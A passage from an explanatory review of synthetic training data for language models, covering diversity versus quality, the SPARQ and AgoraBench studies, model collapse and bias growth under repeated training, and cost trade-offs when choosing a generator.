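Models trained on data with higher diversity scores generally performed better. Texts on 300,000 topics scored higher than texts on 100,000, and the gain levelled off or reversed as the number of texts per topic rose from 10 to 30. Varying the style and intended reader also helped, but combining several topics in one prompt made the texts less varied. The larger model benefited more from diversity. The smaller one soon stopped improving in pretraining but still did better after fine-tuning if its pretraining data had been more varied.

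These results don't separate the effect of variety from that of quality. GPT-4o's texts were more varied than GPT-3.5's, but they were probably also better written and more accurate. Chen and colleagues also tried seven older measures of diversity, which gave inconsistent results. They favoured their own measure partly because it matched the students' performance, so the match is weaker evidence than it would be if they had chosen the measure in advance.

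### Harder problems, wrong answers and variety

*SPARQ* (Havrilla, Hughes and colleagues, 2025) varied the quality and diversity of synthetic math problems separately. A tuned 27-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model wrote new problems based on MATH, a set of competition problems. The 9-billion-parameter student, already fine-tuned on MATH, tried each new problem 16 times, and the researchers dropped problems that it solved in fewer than 10% or more than 90% of attempts. They rated the remaining problems' quality by difficulty, counting harder problems as better. They measured diversity by the number of different mathematical skills the problems required.

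They selected sets of 4,096 to 32,768 problems from the remaining 150,000 or so in four ways: at random, for difficulty, for diversity, or for both difficulty and diversity. Selecting for both worked best at nearly every size. With about 32,000 examples selected this way, the student scored 45.5% on MATH, up from 38% before the extra training and close to the 47% it reached with 500,000 unselected examples.

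Difficulty alone helped more than diversity alone on MATH, where the test resembles the original training problems, but diversity helped more on the AIME, a harder competition. With 96 attempts per problem, the student solved 25% of AIME problems after training on the diverse set and 19% after training on a random one. The advantage was clear only with about 16 or more attempts per problem. An AIME exam has 15 questions, so a few problems could account for the gap of six percentage points.

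The harder problems also had more wrong answers, judging by how often Gemini 2.5 Flash's answers differed from the intended ones, though some of those differences may have been Gemini's mistakes. Even so, a student model trained on harder problems scored over 2.5 points higher on MATH than one trained on easier ones. Some wrong answers in fine-tuning data can therefore be acceptable if the problems are useful in other ways.

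Errors did more damage when faulty problems were used to generate new ones. In another version, the researchers used the hardest new problems as starting points for more problems and spread the starting points evenly over combinations of skills. The resulting training set covered about 3,000 combinations, compared with 2,000 for the simplest method, but the student trained on it scored 44% instead of 47%. Havrilla and colleagues suggest that this happened because faulty problems that looked hard led to more faulty problems, and because the method yielded fewer usable problems for the same amount of computation.

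Selecting difficult examples can make results worse if nobody has checked the labels. *Synthetic Data Characterization via Training Dynamics* (2026) ranked examples by how consistently a model predicted their labels correctly during training, then trained student models on the top third. With synthetic data, these easily learned examples tended to give better and more consistent results, especially on unfamiliar kinds of text. Examples that a model keeps getting wrong may have wrong labels. In the maths experiment, by contrast, every problem came with a solution that reached the intended answer.

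Selecting for variety doesn't always help either. *Data-Efficient Curation for Multimodal Reasoning under Fixed Training Protocols* (2026) tested it on problems that combine text and images. In one collection, selecting for difficulty gave a score of 46.4, two ways of selecting for variety each gave 45.3, and combining difficulty with one of those two gave 44.4. Selection can't add topics that a collection lacks, and it can remove good examples of common topics.

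Filtering for diversity also makes the dataset smaller. In *Dynamic Context Evolution for Scalable Synthetic Data Generation* (2026), a strict diversity filter left only 197 training examples for one classifier. Loosening the filter solved the problem, so the classifier had needed more examples rather than more varied ones. Generating varied texts from the start avoids this loss. *Multi-Sample Prompting and Actor-Critic Prompt Optimization for Diverse Synthetic Data Generation* (2025) compared requests for one text with requests for twenty at once. The batches of twenty were more varied in wording and meaning, and classifiers trained on them scored 11 to 44 points higher on three tasks.

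### Predicting a student's gain from the data

Ideally, developers could judge a dataset before training on it. In *Evaluating Language Models as Synthetic Data Generators*, Kim, Suk and colleagues (2024) looked for properties that predict how much a student model improves when trained on the data. Their benchmark, AgoraBench, compares generators on maths, code and following instructions. Each generator writes 10,000 new items, answers 10,000 existing requests, or improves 10,000 existing items. The student is always the base version of Llama 3.1 8B.

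The score is the share of the improvement from Meta's own tuning that the synthetic data reproduces:

gain = (student after training − base model) / (Meta's tuned model − base model) × 100

If the base model scores 20, Meta's tuned version scores 60 and the new student scores 40, the gain is 50%. The table shows average gains for six tuned generators and their 2024 prices per million output tokens.

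| Generator | New items | Answers | Improving items | Price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 46.8% | 35.2% | 6.7% | $10.00 |
| GPT-4o mini | 25.3% | 26.9% | 5.5% | $0.60 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 24.1% | 28.8% | 17.9% | $15.00 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 10.1% | 24.0% | −0.2% | $1.79 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 24.9% | 21.5% | −4.1% | $0.40 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 22.8% | 19.4% | 5.6% | $0.055 |

A model that solves problems well does not necessarily write good training data. For new programming tasks, data from the smallest Llama model gave a gain of 55.7%, compared with 12.6% for data from the largest. Writing and correcting are also different skills. GPT-4o was by far the best at writing new items, while Claude was the best at improving existing ones. This difference supports Zhu and colleagues' explanation of why BARE's correction step sometimes made the data worse.

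Kim and colleagues measured the difficulty of the requests, the quality of the answers, how unexpected the answers were to the untrained student, and the diversity of both requests and answers. They used five combinations of these measures and the generator's own problem-solving scores to predict the students' gains, and the combinations explained 32.5% of the variance. They also report that the combinations explain 93.4% of the variance in the gains, but that figure comes from a principal component analysis, which shows how well the combinations summarise the measurements themselves.

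The measures also contributed about equally to the combinations, between 9% and 12% each. These shares are little evidence of whether a student gains more from diversity or from quality, because a measure can vary a lot between datasets without affecting the student. The benchmark also covers only part of the range of diversity, because none of its generators are base models.

### Training repeatedly on model output

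Lost variety matters more when a model trained on synthetic data later generates training data itself. Suppose a kind of text makes up one in 10,000 real texts. A set of 10,000 random samples has a 37% chance of containing none. A model trained only on a set with none will probably produce this kind of text even more rarely, and later models can't learn it from that model's output. Low sampling temperatures and instruction tuning speed up the loss because they favour common texts. Researchers call this progressive loss model collapse.

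Including real data in each training set can keep rare kinds of text from disappearing, although they remain less common than they should be. Suppose a kind of text makes up 1% of real text, and each model writes it half as often as it saw it in training. If every new model learns only from the previous one's output, the share falls to about 0.001% after ten rounds. If half of each training set is real, the share in the training data settles at 0.67%. If a tenth is real, it settles at 0.18%. *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon* (Proskurina, Gourru and Velcin, 2026) reviews earlier research that similarly found that enough human text can prevent or weaken collapse.

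Too much synthetic text can also hurt a model within a single round of pretraining. Chen and colleagues mixed 12.9 billion synthetic tokens with real text at different weights. The trained model improved as the weight rose to the equivalent of 20 billion tokens, but got much worse above 34 billion. At that weight, the model trained on each synthetic text more than two and a half times, so repetition may have been the cause.

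Proskurina, Gourru and Velcin studied how repeated training affects gender bias. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small base model, on 27,752 human-written biographies spread evenly over 28 professions. The model then wrote new biographies to train on, and they repeated this for five rounds. In one version, the model continued the first 30 tokens of each human biography, so about half the text was still human. In the other, it wrote whole biographies after seeing three examples.

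In the bias test, the model chooses between a person's real profession and a similar one, such as nurse and physician. The gap is the typical difference in accuracy between men's and women's biographies within a profession. MMLU, a test of general knowledge, shows how much other ability the model kept. The table compares four rounds of synthetic text with four more rounds of the original biographies.

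| Training | Gender gap | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 13.2 points | 42.1% |
| Human biographies again | 12.6 | 34.6% |
| Continued human openings | 20.4 | 33.8% |
| Whole biographies | 13.9 | 26.9% |
| Continued human openings, fresh model each round | 18.3 | 39.3% |
| Whole biographies, fresh model each round | 19.7 | 39.4% |

The gap grew in most of the synthetic versions but not with human text, so repeated training alone does not explain it. Most of the loss in general knowledge, however, probably came from repeated training on one narrow kind of text, because four more rounds of human biographies lowered the MMLU score almost as much as four rounds of continued openings did.

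The researchers conclude that bias grows before other signs of collapse appear. This fits the results from versions that started from a fresh model each round, where the gap had already grown by 3 to 4 points after one round while MMLU had hardly changed. It fits less well for whole biographies written by a continuously trained model, where the gap peaked at 18.8 points in the second round and then shrank as the model became less accurate, perhaps because a model that is guessing treats men and women more equally.

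The figures for single professions are also very noisy. In one version, the gap for nurses went from 9 points to 49 and back to 12. More runs and larger models would show how reliable the increase is.

Variety of wording changed little in most professions while the gaps changed a lot, so a developer who monitored only vocabulary could miss a growing bias. Keeping the human-written openings did not prevent the bias from growing, even though they made up about half of each biography. It would be safer to check separately how well the data and the student model represent each group that matters.

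### Conditions for choosing a generator

The choice between a base model and a tuned one depends mostly on the task. For a classifier with a few clear categories, a tuned model is usually good enough, and its typical examples may also help. A base model with well-chosen examples is better for a test set, or for any dataset that people will study in place of real data. Open-ended writing also needs a wide range of outputs, but stories from a base model need a quality filter. If each problem has a single answer, the variety has to come mainly from the problems, so a developer can use a base model or varied source material to create the problems and a tuned model to write the solutions.

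A reliable checker makes a base model more attractive because it removes the model's mistakes before the student trains on the data. For maths, voting among several attempts can serve as a rough check. Without any check, an instruction-tuned model is a safer source of answers. The data is still worth checking despite the tolerance for errors in the maths experiment, particularly if it will be used to generate more data.

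A very small dataset favours a tuned model, because extra variety can't help until there are enough usable examples. A large dataset may favour a base model, but mainly when the developer has few topics, documents or examples to vary the prompts with, as BARE's results on GSM8K suggest.

Stronger students may benefit from more variety, as the larger model did in pretraining, but the evidence is limited to small models. A student that can already do the task may not gain from variety or quality. In *EPSVec*, a language model classified real film reviews with a few synthetic ones in its prompt. Its accuracy was 93% to 95% whichever generator produced the synthetic reviews, while the accuracy of BERT students trained on the same sets ranged from 54% to 87%.

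The remaining condition is the cost of a usable item, which includes the cost of checking rejected drafts. At AgoraBench's prices, ignoring the prompt, a 500-token draft costs half a cent from GPT-4o and about 0.003 cents from an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. Suppose a base model of that size costs the same and needs 30 drafts per usable item, as in the stricter telecommunications test, while GPT-4o needs 1.3. If checking is free, a usable item costs about 0.08 cents from the base model and 0.65 cents from GPT-4o. If each check costs one cent, a usable item costs about 30 cents from the base model and 2 cents from GPT-4o.
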